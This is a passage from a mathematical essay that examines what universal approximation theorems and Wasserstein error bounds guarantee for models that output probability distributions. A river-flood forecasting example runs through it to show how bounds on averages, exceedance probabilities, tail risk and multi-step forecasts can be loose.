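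Kratsios also works out when fewer laws or points are enough. If the outputs lie on a $q$-dimensional surface, and the law puts enough probability near every point of it, $Q$ grows only like $\varepsilon_Q^{-q}$. Ten gauges that rise and fall together with a single flood wave would be close to the case $q=1$. $N$ depends on how varied the laws are. If the river's law always had the same shape and only its position changed, it could move by at most 1 m across the whole cube, and 20 laws would cover every case. If its width also varied, the number would be on the order of $20^2$. Both conditions are plausible for some rivers, but they are assumptions, and the network must still infer which law applies from five measurements.

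Another of his results requires accuracy only near the training data, which is how it seems to avoid the curse of dimensionality for every continuous target. For Lipschitz targets, this region is a patch around one training input, with a radius that is a constant times the tolerance, plus a small margin. If the constant is 1, the river's patch has a radius of about 0.05, and the true law changes by only about 0.05 m within it. A model that returned the same law throughout the patch would do nearly as well. The result is correct, but it gives little reason to expect a small network to be accurate across the cube.

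Universality is at least as common among models that output distributions as among models that output numbers. In *An Approximation Theory for Metric Space-Valued Functions*, Kratsios, Liu and colleagues (2023) build universal approximators for continuous maps between arbitrary Polish metric spaces, a class that includes practically every type of input and output in use.

### When the input is a distribution too

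Flood forecasters often start from an ensemble of rainfall scenarios. The input is a distribution $\mu$ of rainfall, and the target is a map $F$ that takes $\mu$ to a distribution $F(\mu)$ of river levels. A natural model converts each scenario $x$ into one level $G(\mu,x)$, which may depend on the entire ensemble, and outputs the distribution of the results. Transformers have this structure, since they replace each token (one item of the input, stored as a list of numbers) with a new one computed from that token and all the others.

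Furuya and colleagues prove that such models are not universal. Their simplest example has a point mass at 0 as its only input, and the target output puts half the probability at −1 and half at 1. The model can send the point 0 to only one place $g$, so its output is a point mass at $g$, and

$$W_1=\tfrac12|g+1|+\tfrac12|g-1|\ge1.$$

A larger network or a better choice of weights makes no difference. In the other example, the input and target have the same number of points. The input has probability ½ at −1 and ½ at 1, and the target has ⅓ at −1 and ⅔ at 1. The model can move the two points but can't change their probabilities. The error is smallest when the points stay where they are. A sixth of the probability would then have to travel a distance of 2 to match the target, so the error is ⅓.

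When all the rainfall scenarios for the river agree, the model returns a single level. If the true distribution is the two-humped one, because nobody knows whether the gate will open, every single level is at least 1 m away from it in $W_1$, which is twenty times the promised 0.05 m. Bayesian updating, which Furuya and colleagues mention, uses new data to change the probabilities of the scenarios but not the scenarios themselves, so a model that only moves scenarios can't in general reproduce it.

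Universality returns if the inputs contain no point masses, in a sense that has to hold uniformly. Let $K$ be a compact family of input distributions. The uniform level set condition requires a continuous function $\varphi(\mu,x)$, a kind of score for each scenario, such that

$$\sup_{\mu\in K}\ \sup_{t}\ \mu\big(\{x:|\varphi(\mu,x)-t|\le r\}\big)\to0\quad\text{as } r\to0.$$

The condition requires that, for every distribution in the family, no narrow band of scores holds much probability. If the rainfall distributions all had densities below a common limit, the rainfall itself would serve as the score. The condition also holds for every compact family of distributions on the real line without point masses, and for some families supported on curves. Furuya and colleagues show that the condition is sufficient, but leave open whether it is necessary.

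The proof uses the score to extract a random number from the input. It replaces each scenario's score with its rank, the share of the distribution that has a lower score. Without point masses, the ranks are uniform between 0 and 1, so they can serve as $z$. The proof then applies the smoothed step function from the generator to the ranks, with step positions that now depend on $\mu$.

This works in theory however narrow the input distribution is, but a narrower distribution requires a steeper map. If the rainfall scenarios all lie within a thousandth of a millimetre of each other, the model has to stretch that interval over the 3 m from the bottom of the lower hump to the top of the upper one. The last digits of the rainfall figures then determine each scenario's level, effectively at random, and a rounding error can shift it by metres.

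Furuya and colleagues combine this result with an earlier theorem from *Transformers are Universal In-context Learners* on approximating the conversion of a single token in its context. They show that deep transformers can approximate every continuous $F$ on a family that meets the condition, but they give no bound on the number of weights. The condition also excludes the inputs that real transformers receive, because a finite number of tokens forms a collection of point masses.

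They describe two ways around this. The first treats the tokens as a sample from a distribution without point masses and bounds the sampling error separately. The second adds a little Gaussian noise to the input, which spreads out every point mass and makes the condition unnecessary. In one dimension, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ shifts the input by at most $0.8\,\sigma$ in $W_1$, and since $F$ is continuous, the change in the target can be made arbitrarily small by choosing a small enough $\sigma$.

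The obstruction matters mostly for small ensembles and for ensembles with many identical members. With $n$ different tokens of equal weight, a map can divide the target law into $n$ slices of probability $1/n$ and send each token to the median of one slice. For levels between 0 and 10 m, the error is then at most $5/n$ metres, so 100 different scenarios are enough for 0.05 m. But even with 100 scenarios, no continuous map can keep the error this small as the scenarios merge. A language model avoids the problem because its final softmax assigns a probability to each possible next token, so its output is a histogram, like that of the 200 point masses above.

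Lavenant and Savaré (2026), in *Continuous transformations of probability measures and their transport representations*, restrict the target maps instead of the inputs. They call a map $F$ non-splitting if, for every finite collection of points with rational probabilities, it may move or merge the points but never divides one point's probability. Every continuous non-splitting map can be written exactly as a pushforward, but the function $G$ may be discontinuous. If $F$ is also Lipschitz in Wasserstein distance, $G$ is continuous at all points that the input distribution can produce. On a compact domain, transformers can then approximate $F$ uniformly over all input distributions, including finite sets of tokens.

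A deterministic flood simulator is non-splitting because it maps each rainfall scenario to one water level, without dividing the scenario's probability among several. The river itself lacks this property, since the same rainfall can lead to many levels. Telling the two cases apart can be hard. Deciding whether some map turns a given finite collection of weighted points into two equally likely points is computationally hard in general, because it amounts to dividing the points' probabilities into two groups with equal sums, which is NP-complete.

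The river model needs neither restriction, because it has its own random input $z$. Furuya and colleagues prove a version of their theorem in which the randomness comes from a separate source, such as a fixed Gaussian, and the inputs may be any compact family, including point masses. A set of five measurements counts as a point mass. So for every tolerance there is a continuous function of $x$ and $z$ whose output distribution is within that tolerance of $P_x$ at every $x$ in the cube, and an ordinary feedforward network can approximate that function. Whether a theorem applies to a particular model can therefore depend on where the model's randomness comes from.

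### Over which inputs the error is small

Kratsios's main theorem and the theorems of Furuya and colleagues bound the error at every input in a set. Other results have weaker bounds that look much the same when someone quotes only the figure. Kratsios has one for targets with jumps, which might arise when a dam starts to release water at a fixed threshold. If $X$ is a random input, then for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 some model satisfies

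$$\Pr\big(W_1(P_X,\hat T(X))\le\varepsilon\big)\ge1-\varepsilon.$$

The proof uses Lusin's theorem to remove a set of inputs with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so that the target is continuous on the rest and the main theorem applies there. The error on the removed inputs has no bound, and these inputs are as hard to locate as the misclassified ones in Cybenko's result. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the river model may be arbitrarily wrong on up to 5% of days, or about 18 days a year. A smaller $\varepsilon$ may require a larger network.

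A bound on the average error allows large errors on a small share of inputs. By Markov's inequality, if the average is 0.05 m, then at most 5% of inputs can have an error of 1 m or more, and at most 1% can have an error of 5 m or more. If dangerous floods follow 1% of days, a model could be 5 m off before every flood and exact on all other days, and its average error would be exactly 0.05 m, which still meets the bound. The average also depends on how often each kind of day occurs, so a figure for a dry decade need not hold for a wet one.

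Experiments usually report averages, even when the accompanying theorem is about the worst case. In most of his tests, Kratsios trained the model on 1,000 random draws from the law at each training input and evaluated it on 100 new inputs within 0.1 of the training inputs. A river, by comparison, supplies only one level per day. In a problem with 100 inputs and noise that varied with the input, the average $W_1$ error was 1.03, compared with 9.1 for the best of the other models that output distributions. In another experiment, the targets were the laws of a randomly fluctuating process, and the test error rose from 0.00002 to 0.23 as he made the process more complicated, partly because the laws became wider. The theorem allows an arbitrarily small error for all of these targets, so it can't explain why the trained models did so much better on some than on others.

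An average does limit the worst case if the network's law, like the river's, can change only slowly. Suppose that both have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, measuring the distance between inputs by the largest change in any one measurement. An error of $E$ metres at one input can then fall by at most 2 m per unit of distance, so the inputs nearby must have large errors too, and these push up the average. They push it up least at a corner of the cube, where the fewest inputs are nearby. If the inputs are uniform on the cube, an error of $E$ at a corner implies an average of at least

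$$\int_0^{E/2}(E-2r)\,5r^4\,dr=\frac{E^6}{192},$$

and setting this equal to 0.05 gives $E\approx1.46$ m. That is much better than 5 m, but still 29 times the average. The corner in question may be the one where all five measurements are at their highest, as they might be before a major flood. Real measurements reach it far less often than uniform ones would, so a low average says even less about the error there.

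## What an error in Wasserstein distance means for the quantities that matter

In its best form, the guarantee is a $W_1$ error of at most 0.05 m at every input in the cube. A flood office needs other quantities: tomorrow's average level, the expected damage, the probability that the water tops the 4 m wall, and how high the river gets on the worst days. The 0.05 m bound is a good guarantee for the averages but almost none for the worst days.

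### Averages

On the real line, $W_1$ has three equivalent forms besides the transport definition, which Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, collect in one lemma. Let $X$ be a draw from $P$ and $Y$ a draw from $Q$, and let $F(s)$ and $G(s)$ be the probabilities that $X$ and $Y$ are at most $s$. Then

$$W_1(P,Q)=\sup_{f}\big|\mathbb{E}f(X)-\mathbb{E}f(Y)\big|=\int|F(s)-G(s)|\,ds=\int_0^1|F^{-1}(\beta)-G^{-1}(\beta)|\,d\beta,$$

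where $f$ runs over all functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1. The first equality is Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. The second expression is the area between the two curves $F$ and $G$, and the third is the same area measured sideways. It uses the quantile $F^{-1}(\beta)$, the level that the river stays below with probability $\beta$.

Half of the duality is easy. Pair the draws $X$ and $Y$ in any way. Since $f$ changes by at most $|X-Y|$ between them, its two averages differ by at most $\mathbb{E}|X-Y|$, and under the best pairing that is $W_1$. For the other half we need a function that reaches this limit. Integration by parts gives

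$$\mathbb{E}f(X)-\mathbb{E}f(Y)=\int f'(s)\,\big(G(s)-F(s)\big)\,ds,$$

so let $f$ rise with slope 1 wherever $G$ is above $F$ and fall with slope 1 wherever it is below. The integral is then the whole area between the curves.

If $W_1\le\varepsilon$, the average of any function with Lipschitz constant $L$ is right to within $L\varepsilon$, because such a function is $L$ times one with constant 1. The function $f(y)=y$ has constant 1, so the network's mean level is within 0.05 m of the true mean. If flooding costs €200,000 for each metre of water above the wall, the expected damage is right to within €10,000. Kratsios derives the bound on the mean as a corollary of his main theorem, and a second corollary bounds the error in averages of arbitrary Lipschitz functions. Both hold at every input at once.

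That is an absolute error, and on most days the expected damage is much smaller than the error. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the water reaches half a metre above the wall, and otherwise it stays below. The expected damage is €1,000, but under the guarantee the model's forecast could be anywhere from €0 to €11,000. Over a year of such days, the expected damage is €365,000, and the forecast total could be off by up to €3.65 million.

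The damage also has to increase gradually. If a pumping station behind the wall fails as soon as any water gets over, the damage jumps by €1 million at 4 m and has no Lipschitz constant. The expected damage then depends on the probability that water tops the wall, which duality does not bound directly.

### The probability of topping the wall

That probability is the average of a function equal to 1 above 4 m and 0 below. The function jumps, but a ramp can stand in for it. Let the ramp rise from 0 at $4-h$ to 1 at 4 m, so that its Lipschitz constant is $1/h$, and let $C$ be an upper limit on the density of the true law. Then

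$$Q(\text{above }4)\le\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{ramp}]\le\mathbb{E}_P[\text{ramp}]+\frac{\varepsilon}{h}\le P(\text{above }4)+\frac{Ch}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{h}.$$

The term $Ch/2$ appears because the ramp averages ½ over its width, where the true law has at most $Ch$ of probability. A ramp that starts at 4 m instead gives the same limit in the other direction. The sum is smallest at $h=\sqrt{2\varepsilon/C}$, where the error in the probability is at most

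$$\sqrt{2C\varepsilon}.$$

*Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) derives the bound this way, and Pagès and Panloup obtain the same constant in *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and discrepancies versus Wasserstein distances* (2026). Only one of the two laws needs a density, so the bound also covers models like Kratsios's, whose outputs consist of finitely many point masses.

For the river, $C=0.5$ per metre and $\varepsilon=0.05$ m, so the bound is 22 percentage points. It cannot be improved without further assumptions. Suppose the true distribution has 22% of its probability spread evenly between 4 and 4.45 m and the rest below the wall, and the model otherwise matches it but puts that 22% at exactly 4 m. The 22% moves by 0.22 m on average, so $W_1$ is 22% of 0.22 m, or 0.05 m. The model's probability that the water tops the wall is then zero, although the true probability is 22%.

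Getting the probability right to within one percentage point would require reducing the error to 0.1 mm, which is far smaller than the ripples on a river. The crude grid for five inputs would then need $10^{20}$ cells instead of 3.2 million.

In practice the error in the probability may be much smaller. If the model's law is the true law shifted by 5 cm, the probability of topping the wall changes by at most 2.5 points. Gaunt and Li (2022), in *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics*, point out that the square-root conversion typically loses accuracy, giving the central limit theorem as an example. The law of a standardised sum of $n$ independent terms approaches the normal law at the rate $n^{-1/2}$ in $W_1$. The conversion turns this into $n^{-1/4}$ for probabilities, although their true rate is also $n^{-1/2}$. But an approximation theorem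 limits only the size of the Wasserstein error, not its shape, so anyone who wants to rely on 2.5 points rather than 22 has to show that the error is a shift.

The limit on the density is essential too. Pagès and Panloup compare a point mass with a law that moves half of that mass slightly to the right. However small the move, the probability of exceeding the original point differs by ½. Suppose a weir holds the river at exactly 4 m on half of all days, and the model puts those days at 4.001 m. Then $W_1$ is half a millimetre, but the forecast probability of topping the 4 m wall is wrong by 50 percentage points.

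Pagès and Panloup state a faster rate for several gauges at once; for two gauges, it is $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ instead of $\varepsilon^{1/2}$. That rate can't hold in general, because the model may be wrong about only one gauge, in the way just described for the wall. The error in the probability is then of order $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, however many other gauges there are.

### High water and the worst days

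Now suppose the model puts no probability above 3.5 m. Any probability that the true law has above the 4 m wall is at least half a metre from the nearest level the model allows, so at most $0.05/0.5=10\%$ of the probability can lie there. The density limit lowers the exact maximum to 8.5%, because the probability can't all sit at the top of the wall and has to spread upwards. The same reasoning limits the probability of levels above 8 m, twice the height of the wall, to $0.05/4.5$, or 1.1%. If the forecast looks like this every day, the water could get that high on up to about four days a year.

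Engineers often ask the reverse question, about the level that the river exceeds with a given probability. This level is a quantile, and to bound its error we need the true density to be high enough rather than low enough. If the density is at least $c$ between the true quantile and the model's, and for some distance beyond, the two differ by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/c}$. Near the middle of a bell-shaped law with a standard deviation of 1 m, the density is at least 0.3 per metre, so the model's median is within 0.58 m of the true one. Where the density drops to zero, a quantile can jump. For example, the sluice-gate river is never between 3 and 4 m. If the model gives the lower range a probability of 48% instead of 50%, the $W_1$ error is 0.04 m, but the 49% quantile is 2.98 m for the river and 4.02 m for the model.

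Expected shortfall at level $\alpha$ is the average over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of outcomes, so at 99% it is the average level in the worst 1% of cases. (Finance also calls it conditional value at risk, or CVaR.) It is the average of the quantiles from $\alpha$ to 1, and the quantile form of $W_1$ gives

$$\big|\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(P)-\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(Q)\big|\le\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1|F^{-1}(\beta)-G^{-1}(\beta)|\,d\beta\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\alpha}.$$

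Prashanth and Bhat prove the same inequality from duality, using the fact that the height of the water above any fixed threshold is a 1-Lipschitz function of the water level. The bound is 0.5 m at 90% and 5 m at 99%, which is half the river's range. The error can be this large because all of the allowed $W_1$ error can fall in the top 1% of outcomes. A model that puts those outcomes 5 m too high and is otherwise correct has a $W_1$ error of exactly 0.05 m. The 99% quantile, a natural choice for the height of a new wall, can be off by almost 5 m.

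### Total variation and KL divergence

Theorems about generative models often use other measures of error. The total variation distance between two laws is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A bound of 0.01 therefore puts every probability within one percentage point of its true value, including the probability of topping the wall. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over outcomes drawn from the true law, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true density to the model's. It measures how far the model's average log-likelihood falls below the true law's, where likelihood is the density assigned to the level that occurred.

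A small $W_1$ error does not bound total variation distance or KL divergence. Point masses at 0 and at $\varepsilon$ are only $\varepsilon$ apart in $W_1$, but their total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, and their KL divergence is infinite. The same is true when the true law has a density and the model's output consists of finitely many levels. The river hits one of those levels with probability 0 and the model does so with probability 1, however many levels there are. No version of Kratsios's theorem can therefore guarantee a small total variation error for such a target.

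Total variation can be large because of differences that don't matter in practice, and $W_1$ is then the better guide. Suppose the true river level is uniform between 2 and 4 m, and the model's distribution is uniform over every other one-millimetre interval in that range. The total variation distance is ½, but $W_1$ is half a millimetre, and no decision about the river depends on which millimetre the level is in.

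Wasserstein distance is a worse guide than KL divergence when the model rules out something that happens. If the model gives no probability to levels above 8 m and the river exceeds 8 m on 1% of days, the KL divergence is infinite, but $W_1$ can still be below 0.05 m. *Beyond the Norm* (Gu, Zhang and Wang, 2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, describes KL divergence as unstable when a model misses part of the tail, and Wasserstein distance as more robust. For a flood office, though, the infinite value is a justified warning, because treating something that happens several times a year as impossible is a serious fault. Wasserstein distance is more robust here because it hardly responds to that fault.

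A small Wasserstein error also doesn't guarantee that the model's law has the right support, meaning the set of levels it can produce. The model can miss levels that the true river reaches, or produce levels that the river never reaches, as the generator for the sluice-gate river did.

Arsenyan, Vardanyan and Dalalyan (2025), in *Assessing the quality of denoising diffusion models in Wasserstein distance*, make the case for Wasserstein distance. They study diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, and they argue that a statistician usually wants the means and variances of the generated data to be right. $W_2$ ensures this, because for any two laws

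$$\big|\mathbb{E}X-\mathbb{E}Y\big|\le W_2\quad\text{and}\quad\Big|\sqrt{\mathbb{E}X^2}-\sqrt{\mathbb{E}Y^2}\Big|\le W_2.$$

Unlike a small Wasserstein distance, a small total variation distance or KL divergence does not guarantee that the model's mean is close to the true mean. In one example, the true law is exponential with mean 1, and the model replaces a share $1/\sqrt n$ of it with a uniform law between $n$ and $n+2$. For $n=10{,}000$, the model replaces 1% of the true law, and both the total variation distance and the KL divergence are about 0.01, but the model's mean is 101 instead of 1.

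The example depends on outcomes that can be arbitrarily extreme. If a river's level stays between 0 and 10 m, no probability can move more than 10 m, so $W_1$ is at most 10 m times the total variation distance. A total variation bound of 0.005 would therefore guarantee the same 0.05 m bound on $W_1$ and also put every probability within half a percentage point. That would be more useful for the river, but it is much harder to obtain, and impossible for models that output finitely many points. For insurance losses or anything else without a practical upper limit, the argument of Arsenyan and colleagues applies in full.

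The argument also requires a bound in $W_2$, and a theorem that bounds only $W_1$ gives a weaker guarantee. Moving a share $\varepsilon/h$ of the probability by a distance $h$ changes the distribution by at most $\varepsilon$ in $W_1$ but adds about $\varepsilon h$ to the variance, so without a limit on the range the variance can be wrong by any amount. The river's range of 0 to 10 m limits this error, but only loosely. If the model's mean is 3 m, the function $(y-3)^2$ has a slope of at most 14 on that range, so the true variance can exceed the model's by at most $14\times0.05=0.7$ m², which is large compared with the true variance of about 1 m².

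If the 0.05 m were a bound on $W_2$, the forecast standard deviation would be within 0.05 m of the true value. This follows from applying the second inequality to the levels after subtracting each law's own mean, which does not increase $W_2$. With no forecast probability above 3.5 m, the true law could put probability at most $0.05^2/4.5^2$ above 8 m, or about one day in 22 years, compared with four days a year under the $W_1$ bound. The error in expected shortfall at 99% would be at most 0.5 m instead of 5 m. Converting a $W_1$ bound into a $W_2$ bound loses most of this improvement, since on a 10 m range $W_1\le0.05$ m implies only $W_2\le\sqrt{10\times0.05}\approx0.71$ m.

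### The worst case around a given forecast

The figure of 22 points holds for any forecast. On a particular day, the flood office has the forecast in hand and can calculate how far the truth might be from it. The laws within 0.05 m of the forecast form what mathematicians call a Wasserstein ball, and the question is which of them gives the flood the highest probability. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, reduce this search over infinitely many laws to a search for one number:

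$$\sup_{W_1(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}P(A)=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\max\big(0,\,1-\lambda\,d(Y,A)\big)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $A$ is the set of levels that count as a flood, and $d(Y,A)$ is the distance from the level $Y$ to that set. The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a penalty per metre. Moving probability into the flood set gains 1 per unit and incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ times the distance, so there is a net gain only for levels closer than $1/\lambda$. To obtain the worst law, we therefore take all the forecast probability within some distance $u$ below the top of the wall and raise it to the top, choosing $u$ so that the Wasserstein distance from the forecast is 0.05 m. The flood probability under this law is the forecast's probability of exceeding $4-u$.

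Suppose today's forecast is close to a normal distribution with mean 2.5 m and standard deviation 1 m, which gives a 6.7% chance that the water tops the wall. The allowance of 0.05 m is enough to move all the probability between 3.34 m and the top of the wall to above the wall, which would raise the chance of a flood to 20%. The limit on the true density lowers this to about 18%. Moving all the forecast's flood probability back below the wall uses less than 0.04 m of the allowance, even with the density limit, so the true chance could be zero. When the forecast is 7%, the theorem therefore guarantees only that the true chance is between 0 and about 18%.

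Earlier work on model risk mostly used KL divergence to define the set of plausible distributions. Blanchet and Murthy object that every distribution at a finite divergence from the forecast gives zero probability to any event the forecast gives zero probability. If the forecast puts no probability above 3.5 m, the worst-case flood probability over such a set is zero, however large the set is. Over a Wasserstein ball, it is 10%, or 8.5% with the density limit. Wasserstein distance has an advantage for this purpose because it allows probability on events that the model may have missed.

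Even when the Wasserstein error is small, a very rare event can be far more likely than the model predicts. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (Ahn, Chen and Zheng, 2026) studies $W_2$ balls of radius $\delta$ around a standard normal law, and events at an increasing distance $r$ from the mean. Under the normal law itself, moving the event from 5 to 10 standard deviations lowers its probability from about $3\times10^{-7}$ to $8\times10^{-24}$. The worst-case probability in the ball eventually falls no faster than $\delta^2/r^2$, which shrinks only by a factor of four when $r$ doubles. If a Wasserstein bound is all that connects a forecast to the true distribution, a thin tail in the forecast is therefore no evidence that the true distribution has one.

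Additional facts about the true law can shrink the set. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *On data-driven robust distortion risk measures for non-negative risks with partial information*, work with balls around the observed data and a family of risk measures that includes expected shortfall. They find the worst law explicitly for a subfamily of these measures, first for the ball alone and then with the mean and one higher moment also known. A river model that adds 5 m to the top 1% of outcomes changes the mean by 0.05 m and the variance by a good deal more, so somebody who knew the true mean and variance precisely could exclude such an error. Both would have to be learned from the river itself, because the approximation theorem does not supply them.

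### Distances that concentrate on the tail

If the worst days matter most, the error measure can focus on them. Gu and colleagues describe variants of Wasserstein distance that keep only the samples above a threshold and then divide by the square of the threshold. For data with many dimensions, another variant selects the points furthest from the origin, such as the outermost 10%, 5% or 1%, and compares their directions. *E4GEN* (2026), which concerns synthetic time series with extreme events, calculates $W_1$ once for all the extreme values and once for the peaks of the events alone. *Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) adds a tail penalty, based on expected shortfall, to training.

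These measures can expose errors that ordinary $W_1$ dilutes. If a model gets the top 1% of levels wrong by 5 m and the rest right, its $W_1$ error is 0.05 m over the whole distribution and 5 m over that 1%. But comparing only the values above a threshold ignores how often they occur. If the model produces floods of exactly the right heights but a tenth as often as the river does, the distance between the two distributions of flood heights is zero. A flood model therefore also needs to do well on a separate measure that Gu and colleagues list, the coverage rate, which is the share of generated scenarios that meet the definition of an extreme event.

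An existing approximation theorem gives weaker guarantees for these measures. By the quantile form of $W_1$, a bound of 0.05 m on the whole law guarantees only an error of at most 5 m on the top 1%, the same figure as for expected shortfall. The distance between levels could instead give high water more weight, for instance by counting each metre above 3.5 m as 100 m. If the model puts no probability above 3.5 m, an error of 0.05 on this scale would limit the true probability of topping the wall to 0.1%. But the true law may then shift by up to 100 units, instead of 1 m, per unit change of input, so the crude grid would have to be 100 times finer in each of its five directions, for a total of $3.2\times10^{16}$ cells.

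### What counts as a small error

Every Wasserstein distance is defined using a distance between single outcomes, which so far has been the difference in metres. This distance can be chosen quite freely. Blanchet and Murthy, for example, require little more than that the transport cost is zero only when probability stays where it is. Changing the cost changes which functions are Lipschitz, and therefore which averages a bound applies to.

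At one extreme is the 0/1 distance, under which any two different outcomes are 1 apart. The Wasserstein distance is then the least amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, which is the total variation distance. Duality gives the same result, because the 1-Lipschitz functions are now all those that vary by at most 1, including the indicator of any event. A bound on this distance therefore limits the error in the probability of every event, but it doesn't distinguish near misses from large ones, since a level of 3.99 m is as far from 4.01 m as it is from 9 m.

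Text has no obvious unit of distance like the metre. One common choice is to count the words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. "The wall will hold" and "The wall will not hold" are one edit apart, although a reader would act on them in opposite ways. A faithful paraphrase of a long report may be hundreds of edits from the original. A bound well below one edit would still be a strong guarantee, because any two different texts are at least one edit apart. An average of 0.05 edits therefore means that at most 5% of the probability moves. But if the distance is the share of words that change, an error of 0.05 on a 200-word bulletin allows ten edits, when inserting a single "not" can reverse the warning.

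The same problem arises with images. Researchers often compare generated pictures with real ones by the Fréchet inception distance, which describes each picture by the features that a pretrained network extracts from it. The distance is the squared $W_2$ distance between two normal distributions, each with the mean and covariance of one set of features. Two pictures are therefore close if the network gives them similar features. Gu and colleagues warn that this network, which was trained on everyday photographs, may extract nothing useful from a weather map. They describe one project on extreme rainfall that trained its own feature extractor on rainfall maps for this reason. If the features don't depend on where the rain falls, the error will be small even when a model puts a storm over the wrong valley.

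## Forecasts over many steps

The river model forecasts the river's level one day ahead. To forecast further, a forecaster can draw a level from tomorrow's forecast, enter it as tomorrow's measurement, draw a level for the day after, and so on. Repeating the whole sequence many times gives a distribution for any later day. An approximation theorem bounds the error of each step, but these errors can build up.

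### How one-step errors add up

For simplicity, let today's level in metres be the only input. Suppose the model's law $Q_x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true law $P_x$ in $W_1$ for every level $x$. Suppose also that the true transition is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning $W_1(P_x,P_y)\le L|x-y|$.

Let $\mu_t$ be the true law of the level after $t$ days, $\nu_t$ the model's, and $e_t$ the $W_1$ distance between them. Both start from the same known level, so $e_0=0$. To bound $e_{t+1}$, start from the model's law $\nu_t$ and take one step with the true transition. The result is within $\varepsilon$ of $\nu_{t+1}$, because the two transitions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every level. It is within $Le_t$ of $\mu_{t+1}$, because under the best pairing the levels of $\nu_t$ and $\mu_t$ are $e_t$ apart on average, and one true step stretches each gap by a factor of at most $L$. Therefore $e_{t+1}\le\varepsilon+Le_t$,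 and after $T$ steps

$$e_T\le\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{T-1}).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$ m, the bound comes to:

| $L$ | 7 days | 30 days | 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.26 m | 0.48 m | 0.50 m |
| 1 | 0.35 m | 1.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 1.1 | 0.47 m | 8.2 m | 58 m |

If $L$ is below 1, the effect of old errors shrinks over time, and the bound never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L)$, which is 0.5 m for $L=0.9$. If $L$ is 1.1, the bound passes 10 m, the river's whole range, after 32 days and is then uninformative. Even a bound of 0.35 m is weak for the flood wall, because the square-root conversion turns it into an allowed error of 59 percentage points in the probability that the water is above 4 m on day seven.

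The bound is sharp. If a change in today's level shifts tomorrow's law by the same amount, and the model is 5 cm too high every day, it is 2.5 m too high after 50 days. Errors that change sign would largely cancel, but an approximation theorem does not determine their signs. Guaranteeing an error of 5 cm after 50 days with $L=1$ would require a one-step error of 1 mm, and with five inputs the crude grid would then need $10^{15}$ cells instead of 3.2 million.

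Knowing more about the river can improve the bound. The factor $L^j$ limits how much an error can grow over $j$ days by assuming the largest possible stretching each day. We can replace it with $L_j$, the Lipschitz constant of the true transition over $j$ days, which may be much smaller. For instance, if the river's level has no effect on its level ten or more days later, only the last ten errors count, and the bound for $L=1.1$ falls from 58 m to 0.8 m.

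For the full river model, the state is all five measurements, so the model would have to output a joint distribution for tomorrow's five values. $L$ would then describe how that distribution changes with today's values. The limit of 1 m per unit of input applies only to the level, so it does not determine this $L$.

### The model's own outputs as inputs

The derivation applies the one-step bound to levels drawn from $\nu_t$, so it holds only if the model's own outputs stay inside the set that the theorem covers. But an error of 0.05 m in $W_1$ still allows 1% of the probability to lie several metres outside that set. If a run has a 1% chance of leaving the set each day, about 40% of 50-day runs leave it at some point, and from then on the theorem no longer bounds the error.

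If the true river never leaves the range, a simple remedy is to clip every draw to that range. Clipping to an interval or a cube never moves a point further from any point inside, so it can't increase the one-step error.

A bound on the average error over past days does not guarantee an accurate forecast over many steps either, because the forecast may reach the levels where the model is least accurate much more often than the river did.

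One could also compare the two processes by starting from the true law $\mu_t$ and taking one step with the model. The one-step bound then has to hold only at levels the real river reaches, but $L$ becomes the Lipschitz constant of the network's law. Universal approximation theorems usually don't bound that constant. A network can stay within 0.05 m of the true law even if its output changes by 0.1 m for a 1 mm change in input, which makes its constant at least 100.

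### Close paths can call for different decisions

So far the target has been the distribution of the level on one future day. Many decisions depend on the entire path, and people make them as readings come in. For these decisions, it is not enough that the model's distribution over paths is close to the true one.

Processes A and B each have two steps. In A, the first value is 0 and the second is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. In B, the first value is $+\delta$ or $-\delta$ with equal probability, and the second is $+1$ after $+\delta$ and $-1$ after $-\delta$. Moving the first value by $\delta$ turns each path of A into a path of B, so the $W_1$ distance between the two path laws is $\delta$.

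Suppose someone bets one euro on the sign of the second value after seeing the first. Under A, the first value gives no information about the sign, so the expected gain is 0. Under B, the first value reveals the sign, so the expected gain is 1, however small $\delta$ is.

For the river, the values could be deviations in metres from the normal level, with $\delta$ equal to 1 mm. An operator has to decide after the first day's reading whether to open a relief channel. If the river behaves like A and the model like B, the operator will plan to wait for that reading, believing that it will remove all the risk. The reading will not help the operator decide, even though the model's $W_1$ error is a fiftieth of the guaranteed 0.05 m.

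Backhoff-Veraguas, Bartl and colleagues (2019), in *Adapted Wasserstein Distances and Stability in Mathematical Finance*, use a similar pair of processes as asset prices. Their version of A is a fair game, and their version of B allows a riskless profit. One might hope to exclude such cases by banning riskless profits, but their second example shows that this doesn't help. The first price is $+1/n$ or $-1/n$. After $+1/n$ the second price is 1 or 0, and after $-1/n$ it is 0 or $-1$, always with equal probability. No strategy makes a riskless profit here. As $n$ grows, the path law approaches a fair game in which the first price is always 0, and a risk-averse trader can do no better there than not to trade. Yet for every large $n$, a trader who buys $k$ units after a rise, or sells $k$ after a fall, gains about $k$ half of the time and loses almost nothing otherwise. (The expected utility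 tends to the average of $U(0)$ and $U(k)$. The paper prints $U(k)$, which looks like a slip and does not affect the conclusion.)

### A distance that respects the order of events

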